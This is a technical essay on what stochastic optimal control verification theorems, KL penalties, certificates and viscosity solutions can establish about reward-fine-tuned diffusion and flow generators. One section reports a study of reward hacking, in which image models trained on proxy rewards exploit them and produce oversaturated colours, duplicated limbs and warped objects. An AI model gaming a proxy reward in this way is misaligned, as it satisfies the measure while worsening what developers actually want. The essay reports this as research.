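# What optimal control verification theory can and cannot certify about fine-tuned generators

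## Generators as controlled random processes

Diffusion models and flow models are machine-learning systems that turn random noise into an output, such as an image, a video clip or a protein structure, through a sequence of small steps. Both are called *generators* here. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, the video model VEO-3 and the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 as examples.

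Developers usually want to improve a generator after training it, for instance so that people like its pictures better. This further training is called fine-tuning. We can write it as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the branch of mathematics that studies how best to steer a process subject to random shocks. Control theory has theorems for proving that a steering rule is the best possible. It is harder to say how much such a proof establishes about the deployed model, and the answer depends largely on how the problem is set up.

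### From noise to an output

An image is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and so a single point in a space of very many dimensions. To generate an image is to draw a point at random from a distribution that favours points resembling real images. The generator starts at a point X_0 of pure noise and moves it until a final time T, when X_T is the output. The rule of motion is

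dX = b(t, X) dt + σ(t) dB.

Here b is the drift, the velocity that a neural network computes for the point from the current time and the point's position. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that starts at zero. Its increments over non-overlapping time intervals are independent, and over an interval of length s each coordinate's increment is Gaussian with variance s. The factor σ(t) scales this noise. The rule is a stochastic differential equation when σ is above zero. If σ = 0, it reduces to an ordinary differential equation, the only randomness is in the starting point, and the generator is a flow model.

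On a computer the equation becomes a loop. With step size h, the Euler–Maruyama method repeats

X ← X + h·b(t, X) + √h·σ(t)·ε,

drawing a fresh standard Gaussian ε each time. A text prompt enters as one more input to b, which the notation leaves out. Holderrieth and Erives state the theorem that makes the continuous equation meaningful: if b is continuously differentiable with a bounded derivative, and σ is continuous, then exactly one process satisfies it.

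The noise level σ is partly a free choice. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives a correction to the drift that keeps the distribution of X_t the same at every time t when σ is raised or lowered. The same pretrained network can therefore run with or without noise, and flow models typically run without it.

### Fine-tuning as an added control

Fine-tuning needs a reward r, a function that assigns a score to a finished output. It might be a model fitted to human preferences, or an object detector that checks whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. The pretrained generator is the base model, and fine-tuning changes its drift. Writing the change as σu gives

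dX = (b(t, X) + σ(t)u(t, X)) dt + σ(t) dB, for t in [0, T].

The function u is the control, and u = 0 gives back the base model. Nobody need store u separately: the developer trains a copy of the network, and u is the difference between the new drift and the old one, divided by σ. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

J(u) = E[ r(X_T) − (α/2) ∫₀ᵀ |u(t, X_t)|² dt ].

The first term is the average reward. The second is the energy of the control, and the weight α > 0 fixes how much reward a given amount of pushing has to earn. (Domingo-Enrich and colleagues minimise a cost instead and set α = 1, so their signs are the other way round.)

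The energy term has a second meaning, and most of the theory rests on it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the average under the first of the logarithm of the ratio between them. Write P^u for the distribution of the whole path from X_0 to X_T under the control, and P^base for the same thing under the base model. Girsanov's theorem then gives

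KL(P^u ‖ P^base) = ½ E ∫₀ᵀ |u(t, X_t)|² dt,

so the second term of J is exactly α times this divergence: the KL penalty.

A single step of the loop shows why. Both models draw the next point from a Gaussian with variance σ²h, and their means differ by hσu. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is h|u|²/2. Adding up the steps gives the integral. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses this step-by-step form, which holds for the finite loop without taking a limit. In the continuous version, the two processes must share the same invertible σ, and a technical condition must ensure that the ratio between the path distributions is a probability density (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*). A further term appears if the two processes start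 from different distributions, but fine-tuning of this kind does not change the starting noise.

This divergence compares paths, but users receive only outputs. The divergence between outputs is never larger than the divergence between paths, so a small penalty guarantees a small shift in the output distribution. A large penalty, however, does not imply a large shift. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects that a path penalty punishes changes in the sampling dynamics even when the output distribution has not changed. *Flow Density Control* (2025) penalizes the divergence between outputs directly, using the objective E[r] − α KL(tuned outputs ‖ base outputs). This objective differs from J and can have a different solution.

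The identity also requires noise. At σ = 0 the term σu vanishes, and changing the drift directly makes the new deterministic paths separate from the old ones, so the KL divergence between the two path distributions is infinite. One remedy is to add noise during training. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) instead keeps the sampler deterministic and uses a penalty that grows with the size of the control, which is a reasonable penalty but no longer a KL divergence.

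### Why stay near the base model

In practice, r only approximates what the developer wants. If it were exact, the main reason to restrain the model would be to keep its outputs varied. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes the true objective worse. They trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro on a human-preference score, on an object detector, on both combined, and on a language-model judge of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on the preference score led to oversaturated colours, and training on the detector led to bare scenes with an object in the middle. All four runs produced duplicated limbs and warped objects.

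The rewards were poorly suited to preventing this. On 202 pairs of one clean and one damaged image, the preference score ranked the clean image higher 108 times, barely better than chance. Janus-Pro generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, but the weakness is in the rewards, which developers of diffusion models also use.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares two public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. Both were trained with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of images per prompt and shifts the model towards the better-scoring ones, but only one was trained with the KL penalty. Their average success rates on 553 prompts were almost the same, 0.91 with the penalty and 0.92 without. These averages don't show that every image from the unpenalised model had the same pale background,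 or that different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Nor do they show that ten prompts lost more than a tenth of their success rate with the unpenalised model, compared with one for the penalised model.

*GARDO* (2025) argues that a constant KL penalty keeps a model from finding good behaviours that the base model lacks, which fits some cases but is too strong as a general rule. In one supporting example from Zhang and Liu, the base model is asked for a purple bear and draws a toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear" and marks as a failure. The penalised model still draws toys, while the unpenalised one draws an animal and passes every time. But on 31 prompts about spatial relations where the base model failed all 32 attempts, the penalised model succeeded 93% of the time. In principle, a finite penalty rules out only outputs that the base model would produce with probability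 zero. The model can still learn any other output if the reward outweighs the penalty.

### Policies, values and the best control

A policy is a rule that picks an action from the current situation. For a generator, the situation is the time t and the half-finished output x, and the action is the push u(t, x), so the control is the policy. It depends only on the current t and x, not on earlier steps. Fine-tuning changes the mean of each step but not the spread, which σ fixes.

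The value function measures how good a situation is if one plays perfectly from there on:

V(t, x) = the largest possible value, over all controls, of E[ r(X_T) − (α/2) ∫ₜᵀ |u|² ds ], given X_t = x.

At time T the control can no longer act, so V(T, x) = r(x). Averaging V(0, x) over the starting noise gives the best J that any control can approach. A control is optimal if it attains V from every t and x. The value function satisfies a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, and the optimal control can be computed from its solution. Reinforcement-learning papers often use "value function" for the score of any given policy and call V the *optimal* value function.

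Nobody can tabulate V for an image generator, because a grid with ten points along each of d coordinates has 10ᵈ entries, which is infeasible even when d is far smaller than the dimension of an image. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (Domingo-Enrich and Han, 2026) explains that this is why the usual practice is to represent the control by a neural network and train it by gradient descent. This training produces a control but does not show how close it is to optimal.

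### Theorems, certificates and estimates

Three sorts of statement get made about a control obtained this way, and people run them together more often than they should.

Domingo-Enrich and Han prove, for an idealised problem, that the critical points of the adjoint matching loss (a training loss for u) coincide with the optimal control when the noise depends on time alone and standard uniqueness assumptions hold. The result assumes that u can be any function and that the loss is an exact average over all possible paths. A network with finitely many weights, trained on finitely many simulated paths until the budget runs out, meets neither condition. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues likewise assume a perfectly trained base model in their derivations. A developer can use such a theorem to claim that the training method has the right target, which is useful because more computing power would not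 fix a method with the wrong one. But the claim is about the method, so it is equally true of a good training run and a botched one.

A certificate for a particular trained model is an object, such as a function or a bound, that implies a claim about that model if it meets stated conditions that can be checked. Suppose an engineer proves from a network's weights that |u(t, x)| ≤ c for every t and x. By Girsanov's theorem, the path divergence is then at most c²T/2. Pinsker's inequality implies that fine-tuning changes the probability of any event by at most c√T/2, even if the event has never appeared in a sample. With c = 0.1 and T = 1, the limit is 0.05, so a kind of image that the base model produces 1% of the time appears at most 6% of the time after fine-tuning.

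The bound is uninformative once c√T reaches 2, a value that a large image model might well exceed. It is also relative to the base model, whose own 1% figure must be justified separately. Finally, the bound applies to the sampler with noise, so the argument does not hold as it stands if the deployed service runs the same network at σ = 0.

The remaining option is to draw samples and count. If an event never occurs in n independent samples, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Zhang and Liu could therefore bound a prompt's success rate below 0.09 after 32 samples without a success, and below 0.023 after 128. A prompt with no observed successes can still have a nonzero success rate. Of 47 prompts that the base model never solved in 32 attempts, 28 had success rates between 0.8% and 5.5% when sampled 128 times. Showing that an event's probability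 is below one in a million takes about three million samples in which it never occurs.

An estimate of this sort has the advantage of measuring the deployed system itself, including its rounding errors, and it needs no theory of how the system was trained. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some figure on these prompts, with these sampler settings and according to this judge. The figure may not hold if users write different prompts, and if the judge makes errors, such as mistaking purple bears for toys, the figure will include them.

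Whether the bound is a certificate or an estimate depends on how the engineer checked that |u| stays below c. If the engineer had only measured |u| along ten thousand simulated paths and found it below c each time, the formulas would be the same, but the bound would not cover states those paths never reached.

### A one-dimensional example

A very small generator makes it possible to see all this by hand. The output is a single number, which one can think of as the brightness of a picture. Take T = 1, start at X_0 = 0, and set b = 0 and σ = 1. The base model is then plain Brownian motion, and its output X_1 follows N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the reward be r(x) = ax for a fixed number a, and let α = 1. The controlled process and the objective become

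dX = u(t, X) dt + dB, J(u) = E[ aX_1 − ½ ∫₀¹ u(t, X_t)² dt ].

If a is positive, the reward increases with brightness without limit, and every push towards brightness uses energy. Applying no control gives J(0) = 0, because the base output averages zero. The starting point is fixed, so all the randomness comes from B. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe the general version of this set-up, called the Föllmer process, in which Brownian motion is steered from the origin to a chosen target distribution over one unit of time.

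The linear reward in this example has no upper or lower bound, whereas some of the standard theorems require one. Mirafzali and Marinescu point out that the best-known formula for the optimal cost, due to Boué and Dupuis, does not cover a terminal cost that is unbounded above, and −ax is such a cost whenever a is not zero. One therefore has to check directly that the relevant averages are finite. This is easy for a Gaussian, because its tails are thin enough that E[exp(aX_1)] is finite for every a.

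## What the verification theorem proves

In the one-dimensional example, a constant push of strength a is an easy guess for a good control. Proving that no other control does better, including controls that respond to the path as it unfolds, is harder and requires a verification theorem. The theorem shows that a smooth solution of the HJB equation is the value function V, and that we can derive an optimal control from it.

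### From the value function to an equation

Suppose the generator is at x at time t, and split the remaining run at a slightly later time t + h. Whatever happens before t + h, the best one can expect afterwards is V(t + h, X_{t+h}). Hence

V(t, x) = sup over u of E[ V(t + h, X_{t+h}) − (α/2) ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ |u|² ds ].

This is the dynamic programming principle, which goes back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s. Under a fixed push u, one step of the Euler–Maruyama loop moves the point by h(b + σu) + √h·σε. A Taylor expansion of V to second order, averaged over ε, gives

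E[V(t + h, X_{t+h})] ≈ V + h [ ∂ₜV + (b + σu)·∇V + (σ²/2)ΔV ].

Here ∇V is the vector of slopes of V in x, and ΔV is the sum of its second derivatives, one per coordinate. The second derivatives survive because the squared noise is of size h, the same order as the drift. Subtracting V from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink leaves the HJB equation:

∂ₜV + b·∇V + (σ²/2)ΔV + max over u of { σu·∇V − (α/2)|u|² } = 0, with V(T, x) = r(x).

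Completing the square solves the maximisation:

σu·∇V − (α/2)|u|² = (σ²/2α)|∇V|² − (α/2)|u − σ∇V/α|².

So the best push is u* = σ∇V/α. It points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and it weakens as the penalty weight α grows. With this push the HJB equation becomes

∂ₜV + b·∇V + (σ²/2)ΔV + (σ²/2α)|∇V|² = 0.

The reward appears only in the terminal condition V(T, x) = r(x), not in this equation. Every constant function therefore solves the equation for any drift b, and the corresponding control is u = 0. An engineer who checked the equation but forgot the terminal condition could mistake the unmodified base model for an optimally fine-tuned one.

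The maximum is finite because the penalty grows faster than the push. Pham (2005), in *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications*, describes the case where the penalty is only proportional to the size of the push. Wherever V is steep enough, pushing harder then always increases the quantity being maximized, so the maximum is infinite and a pair of inequalities has to replace the equation.

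This derivation is heuristic because it assumes that V is smooth enough to expand and that the dynamic programming principle holds. A rigorous proof of the principle is technical, since it requires combining near-optimal controls for all the states the process might reach at t + h. Pham's survey says that a complete, self-contained proof is hard to find in the literature, and it assumes the principle. The verification theorem avoids both difficulties by starting from a function we already have.

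### The theorem and its hypotheses

The version below specialises the one that Pham (2009), in *Continuous-time Stochastic Control and Optimization with Financial Applications*, proves for general controlled diffusions. Assume that b is Lipschitz in x (its slope is bounded), and that σ(t) is bounded and stays above some positive number. A control is admissible if its expected energy E∫|u|² ds is finite. It may depend on the whole history of the noise up to the present, so the competition is wider than the functions u(t, x) that a network can represent. Let w(t, x) be a candidate value function with these properties:

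- Smoothness: w is of class C^{1,2}, meaning that it has one continuous derivative in t and two in x, for t < T. It is also continuous up to and including T.
- Growth: |w(t, x)| ≤ C(1 + |x|²) for some constant C.
- Equation and terminal condition: w solves the HJB equation at every (t, x) with t < T, and w(T, x) = r(x) for every x.
- Attainment: some measurable function û(t, x) achieves the maximum in the HJB equation at every point. For fine-tuning, û = σ∇w/α.
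- Feedback: the equation dX = (b + σû(t, X))dt + σdB has a unique solution from every starting point, and û is admissible along it.

Then w = V, and û is an optimal control.

The theorem applies no matter how w was found, even by guessing, so w can serve as a certificate. But w must satisfy the equation exactly at every point of a space with as many dimensions as the output.

### The proof

Fix a starting point (t, x) and any admissible control u, and let X be the process it produces. Itô's formula is the chain rule for such processes, with the extra second-derivative term already seen in the Taylor expansion. Smoothness is what allows its use:

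w(s, X_s) = w(t, x) + ∫ₜˢ [ ∂ₜw + (b + σu)·∇w + (σ²/2)Δw ] dv + ∫ₜˢ σ∇w·dB.

The bracket equals (α/2)|u|² − (α/2)|u − û|², where û is evaluated at the current time and state. This follows from the HJB equation and the completed square.

One would like to take expectations and drop the last integral, whose increments average zero. This can fail if ∇w becomes very large along the path. The standard remedy is to stop at τₙ, the first time that ∫|σ∇w|² dv reaches n. Up to that time the integral does average zero, so with s′ for the earlier of s and τₙ,

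w(t, x) = E[ w(s′, X_{s′}) ] − (α/2) E∫ₜˢ′ |u|² dv + (α/2) E∫ₜˢ′ |u − û|² dv.

Now let n go to infinity. The growth condition bounds |w| by C(1 + max|X|²). For a Lipschitz drift and a control of finite energy, that bound has a finite mean, so the limit may pass inside the expectation. Next let s rise to T. Continuity at T and the terminal condition turn w(s, X_s) into r(X_T). Writing J(t, x; u) for the expected reward minus penalty from (t, x) onwards, the result is

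w(t, x) = J(t, x; u) + (α/2) E∫ₜᵀ |u − û|² ds.

The last term cannot be negative, so w ≥ J(t, x; u) for every admissible u, and therefore w ≥ V. The feedback hypothesis lets us run the sampler with u = û. The last term then vanishes, so w = J(t, x; û) ≤ V. The two inequalities together give w = V, and û attains V.

The general theorem replaces the square with the amount by which u falls short of the pointwise maximum in the HJB equation. The steps are otherwise the same.

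### Value, existence and optimality

The theorem delivers several conclusions at once, and they need different hypotheses.

The bound w ≥ V needs the weakest assumptions of any part of the theorem, and Pham's textbook states it separately. It holds even if the left side of the HJB equation is negative instead of zero and w(T, ·) lies above r. It does not require that an optimal control exist or that anyone solve the feedback equation.

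The identity w = V can also hold when no control is optimal. In the Brownian example with a = 2, if only pushes strictly smaller than 1 are allowed, a constant push c applied from time 0 yields 2c − c²/2, which approaches 1.5 as c approaches 1 without reaching it. The value function is 2x + 1.5(1 − t), and it solves the HJB equation with a supremum in place of the maximum. No control is optimal because no allowed push attains that supremum.

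The feedback hypothesis can fail separately. Even a simple-looking formula for û may not define a process up to time T. If dX = X³dt + dB, for example, the state can reach infinity before then. Pham's textbook warns that it is not always easy to show that the feedback equation has a solution. Sometimes there is a weaker kind of solution, in which one constructs the Brownian motion together with the process instead of fixing it in advance. *On a Class of Stochastic Optimal Control Problems Related to BSDEs* obtains an optimal feedback control in this way and shows that the feedback equation has only one solution for a fixed feedback law. A solution of this weaker kind is probably enough for a generator, since users see only the distribution of the outputs.

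When all the hypotheses hold, no admissible control does better than û from any starting time and state, even if it also uses earlier states. Giving the network access to all earlier steps of the sampler would therefore not improve this objective.

However, the theorem doesn't supply w, and sometimes no w exists, even for a quadratic reward. With the same Brownian base model, T = 1, α = 1 and the reward changed to r(x) = x², a constant push c from the origin gives an expected reward of c² + 1 and a control penalty of c²/2. The difference grows without bound as c increases, so V is infinite at time 0. The same failure appears in the equation, where trying w = p(t)x² + q(t) gives p′ = −2p² with p(1) = 1, so p(t) = 1/(2t − 1), which blows up as t decreases to ½.

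For fine-tuning with σ > 0, classical results provide smooth solutions to the HJB equation, though the example with r(x) = x² shows that the reward must not grow too fast. This is a case that Pham's survey singles out: the control does not affect the noise, and the noise acts in every direction, so the second derivatives enter the equation linearly. Zhang (2010), in *Stochastic Verification Theorem of Forward-Backward Controlled Systems for Viscosity Solutions*, calls the classical verification theorem "very restrictive" because HJB equations in general have no smooth solution. That criticism is fair for the systems in that paper, where the control may change the noise as well as the drift.

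In this case, w can be even less smooth. The control û = σ∇w/α uses only first derivatives in x, and in *Verification Theorems for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Gozzi and Russo prove a verification theorem for functions that are continuous in time and once differentiable in space. In the present notation, the simplest form of their result requires bounded controls. These arguments do not work without noise.

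### When the optimal control is unique

The identity at the end of the proof also shows that, under the theorem's hypotheses, fine-tuning has exactly one optimal control. If some control u achieves V, then E∫|u − û|² ds must be zero, so u agrees with û at almost every moment along its own path. That path then solves the feedback equation, which has only one solution.

The optimal control is unique because the quadratic penalty gives the maximisation over u a single maximiser at each point. Other penalties or constraints can produce ties. If the reward is zero and the only permitted control values are +1 and −1, every control incurs the same penalty, αT/2, so all of them are optimal. In general, an optimal control must still take one of the maximising values at almost every moment. De Feo (2025), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Measurable Coefficients and Applications*, proves this for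 problems whose coefficients may be discontinuous. For systems whose motion depends on their past, *Path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations related to controlled stochastic functional differential systems* (2012) shows that a control is optimal if and only if it attains the pointwise optimum along its path.

The optimal control is unique only where the sampler goes. With σ > 0, the sampler has some chance of entering any open region at any time after the start, so two continuous optimal controls must agree everywhere. With σ = 0, they may differ off the sampler's path. The network's weights are not unique either, since many choices of weights compute the same function.

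### Checking the Brownian example

With b = 0, σ = 1, α = 1, T = 1 and r(x) = ax, the candidate is

w(t, x) = ax + a²(1 − t)/2.

The derivatives of w are ∂ₜw = −a²/2, ∇w = a and Δw = 0. The left side of the HJB equation is therefore −a²/2 + 0 + 0 + a²/2 = 0, and w satisfies the terminal condition w(1, x) = ax. It is also smooth and grows linearly in x. The pointwise maximum is at û = a, and the feedback equation dX = a dt + dB has the solution X_t = at + B_t with energy a². All the hypotheses hold, so V = w and u* = a.

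The best objective value starting from 0 is V(0, 0) = a²/2. The fine-tuned output follows N(a, 1), so the average reward is a². Subtracting the penalty of a²/2 gives the same value.

A control that does nothing until t = ½ and then pushes with strength 2a produces the output a + B_1, which has the same distribution, N(a, 1), as the optimal control's output. Its penalty is ½·(2a)²·½ = a², so its objective is 0, no better than the base model's. Users could not tell the two fine-tuned generators apart, but only one is optimal, because the theorem certifies optimality for J, which includes the path penalty.

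### Two solutions, one value function

Fine-tuning has a final time, and there the terminal condition picks out the right solution. If the process runs forever, something else has to do this job. Consider a single number x with no noise,

dx = (x + u) dt, maximising −∫₀^∞ u² dt.

Nothing in the problem depends on the clock, so V depends on x alone, and the HJB equation reads

max over u of { (x + u)w′(x) − u² } = 0.

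The maximum is at u = w′/2, which leaves xw′ + (w′)²/4 = 0. So either w′ = 0 or w′ = −4x, and two solutions are w = 0 and w = −2x². Both are smooth and grow at most quadratically, and the feedback equation for each is easy to solve.

The solution w = 0 gives u = 0. The state then grows as x₀eᵗ, but the objective penalizes only control, so the total is 0. No control can do better, so V = 0. The solution w = −2x² gives u = −2x. The state then decays as x₀e⁻ᵗ, which the objective does not reward, and the control penalty is ∫4x₀²e⁻²ᵗ dt = 2x₀².

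Up to a finite time S, the proof still gives

w(x₀) ≥ w(x(S)) − ∫₀ˢ u² dt

for every control. To conclude that w ≥ V, one has to know that w(x(S)) does not drag the right side down as S grows. For w = −2x² and u = 0 it equals −2x₀²e²ˢ, which goes to minus infinity.

Pham's textbook closes the gap with two conditions at infinity, for objectives that discount the future by a factor e^{−βt}. First, the upper limit of e^{−βS}E[w(X_S)] as S → ∞ must be at least 0 for every admissible control. Second, the lower limit must be at most 0 along the candidate's own path. The function w = 0 meets both conditions. The function −2x² meets only the second, so the argument shows only that −2x² ≤ V. Discounting alone doesn't remove the false solution. For β between 0 and 2, it becomes −(2 − β)x², which also meets only the second condition.

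De Feo uses a simpler and stricter condition, that e^{−βS}E|w(X_S)| tend to 0 for every admissible control. When the drift, the noise and the running cost are bounded and the noise acts in every direction, De Feo also proves that V is the only solution with polynomial growth. The false solution −2x² also has polynomial growth, but that result doesn't apply because the drift in the example, x + u, is unbounded. The state can then grow exponentially, faster than the discount factor decays, whereas under a bounded drift its moments grow only polynomially in time.

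An engineer may well prefer the false solution, −2x². The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that a solution of the stationary equation must also correspond to "the correct finite-cost and stabilizing behavior". In this example, those two requirements lead to different functions. Allowing only controls that bring x to 0 defines a different problem, whose correct value function is −2x².

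*Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2017) gives a discrete-time version in which the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of γ at each step. The equation for the coefficient of x² in the cost has the solutions 0, which is the true optimal cost, and γ² − 1, which is the best that a stabilising linear control can achieve. The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, the usual iterative algorithms can find the restricted optimum even where they may fail to find the unrestricted one. An algorithm can therefore converge to an exact solution of the equation and still return the wrong value function. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes the full set of solutions as an open question even for linear systems with quadratic costs.

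### The stochastic maximum principle

Verification demands a function on the whole of time and space. The stochastic maximum principle works along the paths of a single control. It starts from an optimal control, perturbs it slightly, and asks what must be true if no perturbation helps. The main tool is the adjoint process p, which measures how much a small nudge to the state now would change the final reward. For fine-tuning it satisfies

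dp = −(∇b)ᵀp dt + q dB, with p(T) = ∇r(X_T),

where ∇b is the matrix of derivatives of the drift. The condition sits at the end of the run, so this is a backward stochastic differential equation, and the extra unknown q keeps p(t) from depending on noise that has not yet occurred. The principle states that an optimal control must maximise σu·p − (α/2)|u|² at almost every moment, so u = σp/α. When V is smooth, p(t) equals ∇V(t, X_t), and this is the same formula as before.

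According to Pham's survey, Pontryagin introduced the maximum principle in the 1960s for systems without noise, and Bismut, Kushner, Bensoussan and Haussmann extended it to random systems in the 1970s, essentially for noise that the control cannot change. Peng later handled controlled noise by adding a second adjoint process. Fine-tuning does not change the noise coefficient σ, so it needs only the 1970s version.

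The principle is a necessary condition, like a zero derivative in calculus, so poor controls can satisfy it. In the noise-free case dx = u dt with x(0) = 0, T = 1 and α = 1, consider the reward r(x) = −(x² − 1)², which has equal peaks at −1 and 1. Under u = 0 the state stays at 0, where the reward has zero slope. Then p = 0, and u = 0 satisfies the principle with an objective of −1. A constant control u = c gives an objective of −(c² − 1)² − c²/2, which is higher than −1 for every small nonzero c. The best constant controls are c = ±√3/2, with an objective of −7/16.

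The condition becomes sufficient if r is concave and b is linear in x. Let u satisfy it, let u′ be any rival, and let D be the difference between their paths under the same noise. Concavity gives r(X′_T) − r(X_T) ≤ p(T)·D_T. By the product rule, the mean of the right side is E∫σp·(u′ − u)dt, which equals αE∫u·(u′ − u)dt. Subtracting the difference in penalties leaves

J(u′) − J(u) ≤ −(α/2) E∫₀ᵀ |u′ − u|² dt ≤ 0,

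so no rival does better. The Brownian example qualifies, with p = a throughout.

Image generators do not satisfy the conditions of linear drift and concave reward. Their drift is a neural network, which is far from linear. A concave reward would have to score the pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures at least as high as the average of their scores, but averaging two sharp photographs produces a double exposure, which a reward for image quality would typically score lower than either photograph.

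The classical verification theorem does not apply to the two-peaked example, though it would reject u = 0 if it did. From a state slightly to either side of 0, it is best to head for the peak on that side. At time 0, V therefore has slope √3/2 on one side of x = 0 and −√3/2 on the other. Because V is not smooth, the theorem cannot certify even the optimal push.

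## When the value function is not smooth

Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, in the early 1980s to handle value functions with corners. It still determines V uniquely, but it is much less useful for finding the control.

### One value, two best controls

Take a point on a line that moves at speed at most 1, without noise, and reward its final distance from 0:

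dx = u dt, |u| ≤ 1, maximise |x(1)|.

The best plan is to move away from 0 at full speed, which adds the remaining time to the distance. So V(t, x) = |x| + 1 − t. The HJB equation is

∂ₜV + max over |u| ≤ 1 of { u ∂ₓV } = ∂ₜV + |∂ₓV| = 0, with V(1, x) = |x|.

Away from x = 0, the time derivative is −1 and the slope is ±1, so V satisfies the equation. At x = 0 the slope jumps from −1 to 1, so the equation has no meaning there. Starting from x = 0, u = 1 and u = −1 are equally good, so the optimal control is not unique even though V is.

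### Why "almost everywhere" is too weak

An obvious repair is to require the equation to hold only where the derivatives exist. A Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of zero volume.

Change the final reward to zero. Every control then earns 0, so V = 0. But the tent-shaped function

w(t, x) = max(0, 1 − t − |x|)

is also zero at t = 1. Under the tent its derivatives give −1 + 1 = 0, and outside it they are both zero, so w satisfies the equation everywhere except on three lines. It assigns the value 1 to the origin at time 0, which no control can earn. Replacing the 1 by any smaller positive number gives another such function, so there are infinitely many.

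The verification proof fails for the control u = 0, which keeps the point at x = 0. This path stays on the ridge of the tent the whole time, even though the ridge has no area. Along the path w falls from 1 to 0, and the equation does not rule that out because it imposes no condition on the ridge.

A limit of functions that satisfy an equation almost everywhere can also fail to satisfy it. Bressan (2011), in *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Optimal Control Problems*, considers the equation |u′| = 1 on an interval, with u = 0 at both ends. Sawtooth functions satisfy it almost everywhere. As the teeth get smaller, these functions converge uniformly to zero, which satisfies the equation nowhere.

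The false solutions never fall below the value function V. Because |∂ₓw| is convex in the slope, averaging a Lipschitz almost-everywhere solution over small neighbourhoods gives a smooth function with ∂ₜw + |∂ₓw| ≤ 0. That inequality is enough for the upper bound in the verification theorem, as Kohn (1999) also observes in *PDE for Finance Notes*. Shrinking the neighbourhoods then gives w ≥ V. An almost-everywhere solution therefore still gives an upper bound on what any control could achieve, though there may be no control that reaches it.

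### Viscosity solutions

The new definition moves the derivatives from w onto smooth test functions φ that touch w at a point. Write H(t, x, p) for everything in the HJB equation except the time derivative, with p in place of the slope, so that the equation reads ∂ₜw + H(t, x, ∇w) = 0. In the example H = |p|. For maximisation with a given final reward, a continuous function w is

- a viscosity subsolution if ∂ₜφ + H(t, x, ∇φ) ≥ 0 wherever a smooth φ touches w from above, so that w − φ has a local maximum;
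- a viscosity supersolution if ∂ₜφ + H(t, x, ∇φ) ≤ 0 wherever a smooth φ touches w from below, so that w − φ has a local minimum.

A viscosity solution is both a subsolution and a supersolution, and equals r at time T. If w is differentiable at a point, any φ touching it there has the same first derivatives, so the two inequalities together give the original equation at that point. For samplers with noise, H also depends on the second derivatives of φ.

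The function φ = 1 − t touches the tent from above along its ridge. There ∂ₜφ + |∂ₓφ| = −1, so the tent is not a subsolution. The true value |x| + 1 − t meets both conditions. No smooth function can touch its corner from above, and any that touches it from below has time derivative −1 and a slope between −1 and 1, so the same sum is at most 0.

Unlike with ordinary equations, reversing the sign of an equation can change its viscosity solutions. In Bressan's example, 1 − |x| is a viscosity solution of |u′| − 1 = 0 but not of 1 − |u′| = 0. A training loss that squares the left side of the equation at random points cannot distinguish these cases, because it is zero for 1 − |x| in both.

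The name "viscosity solution" comes from adding a small term ε∂ₓₓw to the equation, as viscosity does in fluid mechanics. Bressan proves that if the resulting smooth solutions converge uniformly as ε shrinks to 0, their limit is a viscosity solution. Kohn explains that in control problems the extra term corresponds to a little randomness in the motion. With zero final reward, the value is 0 for every ε, so the limit is 0 and not the tent.

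### Comparison, uniqueness and existence

By the comparison principle, if w₁ is a subsolution, w₂ is a supersolution and w₁ ≤ w₂ at time T, then w₁ ≤ w₂ at all earlier times. Two viscosity solutions with the same final reward are therefore equal, since each is at most the other.

The proof idea is easiest to see for smooth functions. Suppose w₁ exceeds w₂ somewhere. Then for a small λ > 0, the function w₁ − w₂ − λ(T − t) has a positive maximum at some time before T (a further small term ensures that the maximum exists). At that maximum, w₁ and w₂ have the same slope in x, so H is the same for both, and the definitions give ∂ₜw₁ ≥ ∂ₜw₂. But ∂ₜ(w₁ − w₂) ≤ −λ there, which is a contradiction.

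Without smoothness, w₁ and w₂ may have no common slope at that point. The standard remedy is to compare them at two nearby points, by maximising

w₁(t, x) − w₂(s, y) − (|x − y|² + |t − s|²)/ε².

The quadratic term supplies a test function for each solution, with the same slope 2(x − y)/ε², and the distance between x and y goes to zero as ε does. Kohn gives this argument for bounded Lipschitz solutions and an H that is Lipschitz in slope and position. The term |∇V|² in fine-tuning is not Lipschitz over all slopes, but Lipschitz solutions have bounded slopes, and the term is Lipschitz on any bounded range of slopes.

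Existence follows from the dynamic programming principle. Suppose φ touches V from below at a point where ∂ₜφ + H is positive. Then, over a short time, some fixed push raises φ, and with it V, by more than the control penalty. Using that push and continuing optimally would beat V, which is impossible. If φ touches V from above where ∂ₜφ + H is negative, every control loses value at a positive rate, so none could come arbitrarily close to V. Neither step requires differentiating V. The *user's guide to viscosity solutions of second order partial differential equations*, by Crandall, Ishii and Lions, describes Perron's method, which instead constructs a solution as the largest subsolution once comparison holds.

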